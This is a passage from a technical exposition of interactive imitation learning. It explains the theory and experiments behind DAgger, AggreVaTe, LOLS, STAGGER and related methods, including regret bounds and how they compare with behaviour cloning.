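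These costs contain more information than DAgger's labels because they distinguish harmless disagreements from disastrous ones, but they are hard to collect. Osa and colleagues note that a simple implementation has to return to the same state repeatedly, which is trivial for a partly tagged sentence but usually impossible for a car. The theory also requires tiny steps. Daumé and colleagues prove their bound using $\alpha = 1/T^3$ and $2T^3\ln T$ rounds, or about 980,000 rounds for a sequence of 50 decisions. They call these values pessimistic and in practice choose $\alpha$ by testing on held-out data.

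SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), Ross and Bagnell's second method, is closer to DAgger because it needs only the expert's action in each state. It starts with the expert in full control, $\pi_0 = \pi^*$. In round $n$ it trains a policy $\hat\pi_n$ on the states that the current mixture reaches and transfers some of the expert's probability to it:

$$\pi_n = \pi_{n-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}(\hat\pi_n - \pi_0).$$

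After $n$ rounds the expert still acts with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. The final controller drops the expert and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

The problem is that those probabilities favour the earliest policies. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 rounds, the final controller uses $\hat\pi_1$ for 11.4% of its decisions, more than any other policy, and $\hat\pi_{20}$ for 1.5%. But $\hat\pi_1$ was trained only on the expert's states, so it is the behaviour clone that the method was meant to improve on. DAgger pools the data instead of the policies, so it ends with one policy trained on data from every round.

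### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with these methods on two games and a handwriting task, running 20 rounds on each. The learners were linear models, small even for 2011.

In Super Tux Kart, each round added one lap of steering labels from the human player. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere, and the game then puts it back in the middle. SMILe, with $\alpha = 0.1$, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger, with $\beta = 0$ after the first round, almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15, which took about 50 minutes of labelling. Behaviour cloning, as before, gained nothing from extra laps. All three methods fitted the same kind of linear function to the same pixel inputs, so the comparison isolates the effects of which states each method trained on and how it combined what it learned from them.

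In Super Mario Bros., the planner was the expert. The learner's input covered a 22 by 22 grid of cells around Mario in each of the last four images, with 14 yes-or-no features per cell (kinds of ground, enemies, items). Mario's condition and his last six actions brought the total to 27,152 features. The learner used four linear classifiers to select which of four buttons to press, five times a second. Each round added 5,000 labels. The stages were randomly generated, about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and fairly easy for a human player. The score was the average distance Mario covered before he died, finished the stage or ran out of time after 60 seconds.

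Behaviour cloning again stopped improving as data accumulated. The planner always jumps well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never show Mario pressed up against one, and the cloned policy would walk into an obstacle and stay there. Every method that trained on the learner's states eventually learned to get unstuck. DAgger went further than SMILe, and further than SEARN at any of the ten values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1. But this was a simplified SEARN that approximated the full cost calculation, so the result is weak evidence about the costs themselves. SEARN was unstable at $\alpha = 1$, as one would expect when each new classifier replaces the old policy outright and the method keeps no memory of earlier rounds.

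The same experiment compared schedules for $\beta$. DAgger averaged 2,980 units with $\beta = 0$ after the first round and 3,030 with $\beta_i = 0.5^{i-1}$, the best of nine decaying schedules. With $0.9^{i-1}$ it learned much more slowly and was still improving when the experiment stopped. Ross and colleagues suggest that some expert control helped because the early policies, acting alone, filled the dataset with examples of Mario stuck in one spot, while occasional expert actions got him unstuck and into new states. The difference of 50 units is under 2%, and picking the best of nine schedules after seeing the results slightly exaggerates its advantage. The safest reading is that the expert should give up control quickly, but that it matters little whether this happens at once or over a few rounds.

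The third task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, with the learner using its prediction for the previous letter as an input. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters, and performance was measured with ten-fold cross-validation. The correct transcription served as the expert, so labeling took no extra work. If the learner misread the second letter of a word, the state for the third letter contained that wrong prediction, but the label was still the true third letter.

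| Training method | Letters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter read separately | 82.0% |
| Previous letter as a clue, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger | 85.5% |

The gain is small, and SEARN matched it at both $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 1$. Only 26 of the 154 input features encode the previously predicted letter. The other 128 are pixels, which earlier mistakes don't change. Words also average only eight letters, so errors have few steps over which to compound. DAgger's advantage was much clearer in the games, where one bad action could change everything on the screen.

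### What the procedure demands

Behaviour cloning can learn from old recordings, but DAgger needs an expert who is available during training. The lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* state the key assumption that the learner can query the expert at any time and in any state during training. This isn't necessary when the correct answers are already recorded, as with handwriting, and it is easy to arrange when the expert is a program. The slides describe a 2018 project by Pan and colleagues on fast off-road driving, in which the expert was a planner that relied on expensive sensors and heavy computation available only during training, while the learner used cheap sensors on the car. A human expert is harder to keep available and has to judge actions without feeling their effects.

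DAgger also requires a setting where the learner can fail safely while it collects data. A car that falls off the track in a game loses a second or two, but a real vehicle may be destroyed. The mixture in step 2 offers little protection because it chooses when the expert acts at random, regardless of how close the car is to the edge. With $\beta = 0.5$, the learner still controls any given three steps in a row one time in eight.

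This problem soon arose outside a simulator. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a 420-gram drone with a single camera to fly between trees. Human pilots turn away from trees early, so their flights contain no hard turns at close range. The pilot could label those turns only once the drone was heading for a tree. As the drone flew, the pilot moved a joystick, and the computer stored the commands without carrying them out. In an indoor arena with artificial trees, the controllers from the first two rounds failed, and the third avoided every obstacle without help. In real forests, the system passed more than 680 trees over three kilometres, at up to 1.5 metres a second.

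To save the drone, the pilot could take over or force a landing when a crash looked likely. The dataset therefore lacked the last moments before impact, which pure DAgger would have included. Ross and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the region the pilot considers safe. For the drone, this meant learning to turn before the pilot would have stepped in.

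## What DAgger guarantees, and on what conditions

Ross and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, DAgger finds a policy whose mistakes do not compound. The proof uses online learning, the theory of making repeated decisions without assuming anything about where the data come from. That suits DAgger because the data in each round depend on how the learner acted.

### Regret in a guessing game

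*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces its subject with a game. In each round $i$, an opponent secretly picks a number $y_i$ between 0 and 1, and the player guesses $x_i$. The player then sees $y_i$ and incurs a loss of $(x_i - y_i)^2$. The opponent may pick at random, follow a pattern, or try to make the player lose.

Against a hostile opponent, no strategy can promise a low total payment. Online learning therefore compares the player with the best single guess, chosen with hindsight and used in every round. The difference after $N$ rounds is the *regret*:

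$$\text{Regret}_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2 - \min_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x-y_i)^2.$$

A strategy is *no-regret* if its average regret per round goes to zero (or below) as $N$ grows, whatever the opponent does. The player may still incur a high loss, but only if every fixed guess would have done so too.

*Follow-the-Leader* is a no-regret strategy for this game. It always makes the guess that would have been best in the rounds so far, which with squared payments is the average of the past numbers. Suppose the opponent alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 and the player opens with 0.5. The player's next guesses are 1, 0.5 and 0.67. After four rounds the player has paid 1.94, while a constant guess of 0.5 would have cost 1, so the regret is 0.94. The regret rises to 1.19 after ten rounds and 1.78 after a hundred, but the average regret per round falls from 0.24 to 0.12 to 0.02.

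The strategy works because the leader, which is the average of the numbers so far, moves less and less. One new number can shift an average of $i$ numbers by at most $1/i$. Orabona's proof compares the real player with an imaginary one who includes each number in the average before guessing it. The imaginary player does at least as well as the best fixed guess, so the real player's regret is at most the extra loss from being one round behind. That extra loss shrinks like $1/i$, and summing it over $N$ rounds gives a regret of at most $4 + 4\ln N$.

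### DAgger as an online game

To turn DAgger into such a game, replace guesses with policies. In round $i$ the learner commits to a policy $\hat\pi_i$ and drives with it. The states it reaches then determine the loss for that round:

$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right].$$

This function assigns a loss to every policy in the class, not just the one that generated the states. Training on all the data collected so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far, which is the Follow-the-Leader algorithm. The learner's own actions fill the role of the opponent, since they determine which states the next loss will cover.

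When $\ell_i$ is applied to $\hat\pi_i$ itself, the result is the policy's disagreement with the expert on its own states, which is exactly what imitation learning wants to make small. Write $\gamma_N$ for the average regret and

$$\epsilon_N = \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)$$

for the *best-in-hindsight loss*, the lowest average loss that any one policy in the class achieves on all the collected states. By the definition of regret,

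$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \le \epsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

The smallest of $N$ numbers is never above their average, so at least one of the policies has a loss of at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$ on its own states. For strongly convex losses (explained below), $\gamma_N$ shrinks like $1/N$, apart from a logarithmic factor. After about $T$ rounds, some policy therefore has a loss of at most $\epsilon_N + O(1/T)$, which is Theorem 3.1 in the DAgger paper. The $O(1/T)$ loss per step is small enough to ignore because it adds up to a constant number of mistakes per run, however long the run is.

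The short road with the left-hand bend shows both terms. The expert drove the first round, which is not counted here. In the first round the learner drove, it disagreed with the expert at six steps out of ten, and in every later round at one. The policy that goes straight in the centre and steers left elsewhere would have disagreed at one step in each of these rounds, so $\epsilon_N = 0.1$. The total regret stays at 0.5, all from the learner's first round, so the average regret is 0.05 after ten rounds and keeps falling. $\epsilon_N$ stays at 0.1 because no policy in the class can distinguish the bend from the straight.

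Sharing control with the expert adds a term to the bound. If the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ at each step, the states in the data can differ from the learner's own by up to $2T\beta_i$ in total probability, so the data provide little information about the learner acting alone until $\beta_i$ is well below $1/T$. With 100 steps, losses of at most 1 and the schedule $0.5^{\,i-1}$, Ross and colleagues' formula gives an extra term of about $22/N$. With $0.9^{\,i-1}$, the term is about $112/N$, so it takes about five times as many rounds to shrink to the same size.

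### From disagreements to cost

A low rate of disagreement is only useful if it keeps the car on the road. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the *cost-to-go*, the expected cost from the present step to the end of the run if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert drives from then on. Suppose that in every state the learner reaches, and for every action $a$,

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u.$$

The number $u$ measures *recoverability*: it is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Theorem 2.2 of the DAgger paper states that if $\pi$ disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of its own states, then

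$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

The proof swaps the learner for the expert one step at a time. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be a driver who follows the learner for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. Then $\pi_{1:T}$ is the learner, $\pi_{1:0}$ is the expert, and

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_{1:t}) - J(\pi_{1:t-1})\right].$$

The two drivers in each bracket behave identically before step $t$, so both reach it with the learner's own distribution of states. At step $t$ the first takes the learner's action and the second takes the expert's, and from step $t+1$ the expert drives both cars. Their costs are equal if the two actions agree, and otherwise the first driver's cost is at most $u$ higher. The bracket is therefore at most $u$ times the probability of disagreement at step $t$, and these probabilities add up to $T\epsilon$.

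The proof for behaviour cloning had to assume the worst for every step after the first mistake. When the loss is measured on the learner's own states, $\epsilon$ already includes later mistakes, so the proof only has to count the harm that each mistake itself causes.

Together, the two theorems imply that DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. Suppose $T = 100$ and the disagreement rate is 0.01. Ignoring the constant, the extra cost is at most 1 if $u = 1$ and at most 100 if $u = 100$. The $T^2\epsilon$ bound for cloning with the same error rate is also 100, which is the most any run can cost.

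The two error rates can differ, however, because the learner's own states may be harder than the expert's. With $u = 5$, DAgger still has the better bound as long as its error rate is less than 20 times cloning's.

### When mistakes are recoverable

The size of $u$ depends on the task and the expert. $u$ can't exceed $T$, and it is at most 1 if the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert. If the expert can bring the car back to normal within five steps of any error, $u$ is about 5, however long the road is. More generally, if the effects of a disturbance fade exponentially at a rate $\delta$ per step under the expert's control, $u$ is of order $1/(1-e^{-\delta})$, or about 2.5 for $\delta = 0.5$ and 20 for $\delta = 0.05$.

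On a road beside a cliff, $u$ is close to $T$, since even the expert can't recover once the car goes over the edge. The definition is pessimistic because it covers every action in every state the learner reaches. A single spot where a sharp right turn would be fatal therefore makes $u$ large for the whole drive, even if the learner always steers correctly there and makes only harmless errors elsewhere.

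Later theory still relies on $u$. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) compares bounds on the number of expert labels needed to reach a given accuracy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound grows like $u^2T^2$ for the paper's interactive, DAgger-style methods and like $T^4$ for cloning. With $T = 100$ and $u = 5$, the interactive bound is 400 times smaller. With $u = T$ the advantage disappears, as it does in the original theorem.

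### When one policy fits all the collected states

The algorithm does not itself ensure that $\epsilon_N$ is small. Ross and colleagues assume that, for any distribution of states, some policy in the class imitates the expert with low loss. This holds if the class contains the expert's policy, but it can fail badly if the learner cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour.

The assumption can also fail when the class contains a policy that performs the task perfectly. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give an example with two decisions, where the policy must use the same number $x$ for both. The first decision moves the system to state $10x$. The expert would then choose an action equal to the state, and the loss is the squared difference between that action and $x$. The policy $x = 0$ has zero loss.

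Suppose the learner starts slightly wrong, at $x = 1$. It reaches state 10, where the expert's label is 10, so the next policy is $x = 10$. That policy reaches state 100. The best fit to the labels 10 and 100 is 55, and the policy after that is 220. Each round adds states that are further out, and no single $x$ fits them all, so $\epsilon_N$ grows without bound and the guarantee becomes useless. If the first decision leads to state $0.5x$ instead, the same procedure converges to 0. The outcome depends on how strongly a change of policy changes the states the learner reaches.

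The example also shows the risk of returning the last policy without testing it. DAgger's guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, which here was the first, or one picked at random and kept for a whole run. Cheng and Boots show that the sequence always converges when a stability constant (the factor of 10 or 0.5 in the example) is below 1, and that a penalty on large changes can restore stability when it is above 1. They also note that practitioners often return the last policy and report good results. Divergence may therefore be uncommon in practice, but the possibility is a reason to keep the validation step.

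### When the loss is convex

Follow-the-Leader works in the guessing game because the squared payment keeps the leader from changing much between rounds. A loss is *convex* if averaging the parameters of two policies never gives a loss above the average of their two losses. It is *strongly convex* if it also curves upwards by at least a fixed positive amount everywhere.

Without that curvature, Follow-the-Leader may not keep regret low. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) notes that its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds when losses are linear. Suppose a player picks $x$ between −1 and 1, and the losses are $-0.5x$, $x$, $-x$, $x$, $-x$, … After the first round the leader is $x = 1$, which has a loss of 1 in the second round. The leader is then $x = -1$, which has a loss of 1 in the third. The player keeps switching between the two ends and has a loss of 1 in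 every round after the first, while staying at 0 would have given no loss at all.

The usual remedy is *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, which adds a penalty that discourages such jumps. According to the slides *Interactive Imitation Learning*, its average regret for convex losses shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. At this rate, DAgger would need around $T^2$ rounds to bring the regret down to $1/T$, instead of the roughly $T$ rounds needed at a rate of $1/N$.

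The kart learner of 2011 meets the strong condition because it fits a linear policy by squared error with a small penalty on large weights. A loss that counts wrong button presses does not meet it, because the count jumps as the parameters change. Li and Zhang prove that with this counting loss, for every horizon $T$ of at least three steps, there is a task on which no method that plays a single policy from the class in each round can be no-regret. Every policy in the class has a loss of at least $(T-1)/T$ on the states it reaches itself, yet one fixed policy has an average loss of at most a half on the pooled states.

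Their fix is to draw a new policy at random at every step of the run. The loss is then linear in the probabilities of the policies, and suitable online algorithms are no-regret. The drawback is that the controller keeps switching between policies, as SMILe's does. Most practitioners instead train on a smooth convex substitute for the count, but Li and Zhang point out that if no policy in the class matches the expert, the substitute may favour a very different policy from the one the count favours.

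Neural networks break the condition in another way, because even a squared loss is not convex in their weights. *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* (Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt, 2022) partly explains why DAgger often works with them anyway. If the class contains the expert's policy and each round of training finds the exact minimum, DAgger's total regret stays below a constant, even if the loss is not convex in the weights. The expert's policy then has zero loss in every round, so the trained policy must agree with the expert in every state collected so far and can err only in new ones.

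The guarantee no longer holds when the policy class does not contain the expert. Lavington and colleagues built a small grid world with a noisy expert whose advice changes from round to round, and DAgger's policy oscillated with that advice. Regularisation stabilised the policy, and in their experiments on larger control tasks, the regularised versions often did better than plain DAgger. Both assumptions are optimistic for a real network, which may be large enough to represent the expert's policy but still fail to learn it in training.

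### When the expert can answer everywhere

The proofs assume that the expert's action is known in every state the learner reaches, including states the expert would never have entered, where a human may hesitate or guess. If the expert steers 0.2 on one visit to a state and 0.4 on another, the best policy steers 0.3 there and has a squared loss of 0.01, which more data won't reduce. Consistently bad advice is worse in one respect, because it is easy to imitate. The learner can then disagree very little with the expert while following its advice off the road. The bound still holds because it only compares the learner with that expert.

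As with behaviour cloning, a low loss does not show how well the learner performs in states without labels. The survey *Physical AI* concludes that adding data helps only if the corrections are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

The theorems above assume unlimited driving in each round. For a finite number of runs, Ross and colleagues add an error term. If losses lie between 0 and 1, this term is at most $1/T$ once the total number of runs reaches $2T^2\ln(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With $T = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 60,000 runs, or six million labels. They expect a finer analysis of strongly convex losses to reduce the number of runs to the order of $T\ln(T/\delta)$, which is about 760 ignoring constant factors.

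In practice, DAgger has needed much less data. A lap of the kart track has about 1,000 steps, so the first formula gives six million laps, but the kart stopped falling off after 15. The theory is a better guide to which properties of a task help DAgger than to how much data it will need.

### Weighing mistakes by their cost

Even when all the conditions hold, DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert alike, regardless of the consequences. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate this problem with a car on a road along a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, nothing the expert does can help, so it just goes straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that minimises disagreement might therefore learn to drive off the cliff immediately.

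Suppose a learner on a 100-step drive can't get every bend right and has to choose between two policies. One misses three bends in a meadow, and each miss puts the car outside the lane for one step. The other misses only the bend above a cliff, halfway along, and loses the remaining 50 steps. When each policy drives its own run, the meadow policy disagrees with the expert three times and the cliff policy disagrees once, so the cliff policy has the lower DAgger loss.

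Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) trains the learner on the expert's cost-to-go instead of the expert's action. In each run, the program picks a random step $t$. The learner drives up to that step, the program tries some action $a$, and the expert drives the rest of the way. The program records the state, the step, the action and the total cost from $t$ onwards. As in DAgger, it pools these records over all rounds, but it trains the next policy to choose actions with a low recorded cost. In the example, the extra cost is 3 for the meadow policy and 50 for the cliff policy, so the learner chooses the meadow policy.

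With enough rounds and data, the guarantee improves to an extra cost of at most $T\epsilon_{\text{class}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the smallest average excess in cost-to-go that a single policy achieves on the collected states. The factor $u$ disappears because each mistake is now weighted by its actual cost instead of the worst possible one. The method resembles SEARN, except that in SEARN's theory the learner finishes the run. In practice, people had often let the expert finish it as a shortcut, which Ross and Bagnell's analysis justifies.

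AggreVaTe, however, gets only one record per run, while DAgger gets a label at every step, so on a 100-step task AggreVaTe collects data a hundred times more slowly. It also requires measuring the cost, which imitation learning was supposed to make unnecessary, and the expert has to take over after a random exploratory action, which may have just sent the car towards the edge. These demands are tolerable in a simulator or when tagging a sentence. For other settings, Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe for refinement.

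The expert's cost-to-go can also be far below what the learner can achieve. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a long, safe one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so its cost-to-go is lower there. If no policy in the class can stay on the narrow road, AggreVaTe will still train the learner to take it, even though the learner could have driven the long road safely.

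Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, adapted the method to neural networks. They keep no pool of old data. After each batch of runs they adjust the weights $\theta$ in the direction that lowers

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a),$$

the expected cost-to-go in the states just visited. This makes cheap actions more likely and expensive ones less so. The convergence proof for convex losses no longer applies, but each update is quick and storage doesn't grow.

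The learner can also outperform an imperfect expert, because the best action in a state may not be the one the expert would have chosen. In simulations with experts trained by reinforcement learning, the learner beat the expert by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart and by 13.7% at walking, and reached 97% of the expert's score at hopping. These scores are for the best policy found so far in each trial, so they slightly overstate the learner's performance.

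Sun and colleagues also compared their method with DAgger on working out the structure of handwritten algebra. Their best network attached 92.4% of symbols correctly, compared with 83.2% for DAgger. But that network had a memory, and the DAgger result came from an earlier project that used a simpler kind of model. Without memory, their method scored 85.1% or 80.0%, depending on the type of update, so most of the difference could come from the model.

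### Learning from a poor expert

AggreVaTe still assumes that the expert is worth following after the exploratory action. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) shows what can go wrong when it isn't. Suppose the learner first chooses between $a$ and $b$. If the expert finishes the run, $a$ leads to a cost of 1 and $b$ to slightly more, so the learner picks $a$. But the learner makes a different second choice from the expert, and with that choice $a$ leads to a cost just under 1 and $b$ to a cost of 0. The learner never finds out that $b$ is better, because it never sees itself finish after $b$.

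Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), tries every available action at each step the learner reaches and compares the final losses, as SEARN does. But in LOLS, a coin toss for each action decides whether the expert or the current learner completes the run.

Chang and colleagues tested this on dependency parsing, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. The table gives the percentage of words linked correctly, with the learner always making the earlier decisions. The bad expert picks an arbitrary legal action every time.

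| Who completes the run | Optimal expert | Mediocre expert | Bad expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, as in AggreVaTe | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Expert or learner, at random | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

The mixture loses almost nothing with a good expert and gains a lot with a bad one. On part-of-speech tagging with an optimal expert, however, it lowered accuracy to 94.1%, from 95.6% when the expert completed every run. The result with the bad expert also shows how far LOLS has moved from imitation. The learner can't learn anything from arbitrary actions, so its progress must come from the final loss, which the program can compute only because it has the correct parse.

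The theory guarantees a policy that either roughly matches the expert and would hardly improve if any single decision were changed, or substantially outperforms the expert. However, the bound includes a residual error that may not vanish, and in the worst case, the number of updates needed to reach a policy that no single change can improve grows like $2^T$.

LOLS also does far more work per example than DAgger. Parsing a 20-word sentence takes about 40 decisions with up to three actions each, so LOLS needs up to 120 runs, or about 2,300 further decisions, where DAgger would need 40 labels. Like SEARN, LOLS has to return to the same state to try each action, so it is better suited to parsing than to driving a real car.

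## When demonstrations alone are enough

Part of the case for DAgger rests on comparing an upper bound of $T^2\epsilon$ for behaviour cloning with one of $uT\epsilon_N$ for DAgger. Both bounds assume an error rate without giving the number of demonstrations needed to reach it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds the loss in terms of the number of demonstrations. Under certain assumptions, this bound doesn't depend on the horizon, and interaction with the expert can't improve on it in general.

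### A bound without the horizon

Suppose the expert is deterministic, the learner's policy class $\Pi$ is finite and contains the expert's policy, and the total cost of any run lies between 0 and $R$. The learner clones $n$ demonstrations by minimising the log loss, $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, summed over every step. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

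The formula does not contain $T$. For a coding agent that either fixes a bug or fails, $R = 1$. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to keep the extra failure rate below 10%, whether a repair takes 8 turns or 80.

The proof uses disagreement per run instead of per step. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree somewhere in a run. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, they take the same actions until their first disagreement, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. The learner does as well as the expert in a run without any disagreement and at most $R$ worse in any other run, so the loss is at most $R\rho$. This bounds the learner's loss on its own states using disagreement measured on the expert's states, without adding a factor of $T$.

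The last step is to show that minimising the log loss makes $\rho$ small. Summed over a run, the log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would produce the expert's entire sequence of actions. A policy that gives each of 50 expert actions a probability of 0.99 gives the whole sequence a probability of only about 0.61. Minimising the log loss therefore fits the policy to whole runs, and by standard results on maximum likelihood, $\rho$ is then on the order of $\ln|\Pi|/n$.

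This is consistent with the $T^2\epsilon$ bound. In the earlier junction example, the learner took the wrong road in 5% of its 50-step runs, so $R\rho = 50 \times 0.05 = 2.5$, the same as $T^2\epsilon$. The two analyses differ in how many demonstrations they require to reach this value. The older analysis guarantees a per-step error of order $\ln|\Pi|/n$, so it requires about $1{,}000\ln|\Pi|$ demonstrations to reach $\epsilon = 0.001$. The newer one requires about $20\ln|\Pi|$ to reach $\rho = 0.05$.

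In the same terms, DAgger's bound is of order $uT\ln|\Pi|/n$, where $n$ is now the number of learner runs that the expert labels in full. When the loss per step can be as high as 1, this bound improves on cloning's only if $u$ is below 1. Foster and colleagues also give a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every algorithm, interactive or not, can lose on the order of $T/n$, even though $u$ is only 1.

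### How the horizon comes back

The loss can still depend on the horizon through $R$. If each step can have a cost of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly with the length of the task.

The loss can also depend on the horizon through the size of the policy class. In forward training, $k$ candidate policies for each step make $k^T$ combinations, so $\ln|\Pi| = T\ln k$ and the loss for cloning grows like $T^2$ again. Rajaraman and colleagues proved their lower bound of order $|S|T^2/N$ for this setting, in which the expert may follow a different rule at every step. Interaction helps here. Foster and colleagues report that later work by Rajaraman and colleagues found a gap between $T^2$ for cloning and $uT$ for interactive methods. But almost every practical system uses one network for all steps, and the gap closes for those systems.

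An expert who chooses at random is harder to copy. It takes many samples to distinguish a driver who goes left half the time from one who goes left 51% of the time. The bound for such experts shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $T = 100$ and a cost of up to 1 per step, bringing the loss down to 1 takes about $100\ln|\Pi|$ demonstrations from a deterministic expert and, in the worst case, about $10{,}000\ln|\Pi|$ from a random one, ignoring constants. Interaction doesn't remove this worst case. The requirement becomes linear in $T$ again if no single action changes the expected remaining cost by much in either direction.

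The assumption most likely to fail is that the class contains the expert's policy. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's states, cloning that minimizes the number of mistakes can lose on the order of $RT\epsilon$. A guarantee without the factor of $T$ then requires some policy in the class to match the expert closely over entire runs, which is hard on a long task.

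Foster and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by giving each learner the same network architecture as its expert, and they scaled the rewards so that the expert's total was the same at every length. Between 50 and 500 steps, the gap between clone and expert barely changed for a simulated walking robot, and it shrank in the Atari game Beamrider, possibly because longer runs contain more data. On a small language task, closing nested brackets in the right order, the gap grew with length. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer strings need a more complex policy, and the expert network's weights did get larger. This fits the theory, but it also means that the gap can grow with length when longer tasks are harder.

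### Paying by the label

Counting demonstrations treats a labelled run of 1,000 steps as one unit, but the person supplying the labels might prefer to count each label. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) shows that counting labels changes the comparison between demonstrations alone and interactive corrections.

Their method, STAGGER, is DAgger with one label per round. The learner drives, the program picks one state at random from the run, the expert labels it, and the policy is updated before the next run. For a deterministic expert in the policy class, the loss after $m$ labels is of order $uT\ln|\Pi|/m$. The same number of labels makes up $m/T$ full demonstrations, for which cloning has a bound of order $RT\ln|\Pi|/m$. If an interactive label costs $C$ times as much as a recorded one, STAGGER has the better bound when $C < R/u$. On a 100-step drive with $R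 = 100$ and $u = 5$, this holds when an interactive label costs less than 20 times as much as a recorded one.

The learner needs fewer labels because it updates its policy after each one. When an expert labels a whole run at once, the learner can't use the first label to choose where to get the second. The drawback of updating after every label is that 100 labels take 100 runs. Li and Zhang assume that runs are free, which is reasonable in a simulator but not with a real car.

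The experiments tested STAGGER on four simulated robots in runs of 1,000 steps. It matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels, and on the two-legged walker it looked worthwhile even if each label cost three times as much. The advantage was smaller on the easier robots. These experiments go beyond the theory, which covers only discrete actions.

Li and Zhang also describe a task where combining demonstrations with corrections helps. An expert drives along the edge of a cliff and occasionally slides onto a safe slope beside it. A wrong action at the edge is fatal, while one on the slope takes the car to a rest area, where a learner that doesn't know how to leave stays until the end of the run. The expert never visits the rest area, so a clone never learns the way out and gets trapped unless its demonstrations cover most of the slope. STAGGER starts with no demonstrations,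 so its early policies keep going over the cliff, and it learns about the rest of the edge very slowly.

The hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations, then asks for labels as before. In this example, the demonstrations cover the edge and a few label requests cover the rest area. In a simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100-step runs, the hybrid was much more efficient than either method alone when it started from 800 recorded steps (the equivalent of eight demonstrations). With only 200 recorded steps, it still had to explore the edge first.

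### When the policy is harder to learn than its value

Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, and a simple second action can repair a bad first one. A learner restricted to policies in its class has to learn the complicated rule if it has only demonstrations. DAgger can skip that rule and learn the repair from a few labelled runs.

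*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into an algorithm called OVI. Suppose an expert passes obstacles on the left or right according to some irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the sky. Copying the expert means learning that habit, but the expert's cost-to-go may be very simple, because both sides are equally good. OVI needs a class of functions that contains this cost-to-go, but not one that contains the expert's policy. Unlike AggreVaTe, it never observes a cost.

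OVI works through the time steps in order and collects expert labels as forward training does. At each step, it searches the class for the cost function under which the current policy does worst relative to the expert, then shifts the policy's probability towards actions with low cost under that function. It repeats this many times and averages the resulting policies. If the averaged policy and the expert differ little under every function in the class, they also differ little under the true cost-to-go, which is in the class.

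Viano and colleagues prove that demonstrations can't replace queries to the expert. They construct a family of two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, where any method limited to demonstrations needs more of them as the number of states grows. OVI needs only one query, in a state that the expert never visits.

The guaranteed number of queries grows like $T^5$, so the theorem is better evidence of what is possible than of how many queries are needed. In experiments on four small control tasks, Viano and colleagues used a simplified version with one policy for all steps. The expert's network had 64 units per layer, and the learners' had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well at 64 units but got worse as the learner's network shrank, while OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with two units. DAgger's decline suggests that access to the expert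 was not enough, and that what the learner tried to fit also mattered.

### Continuous actions

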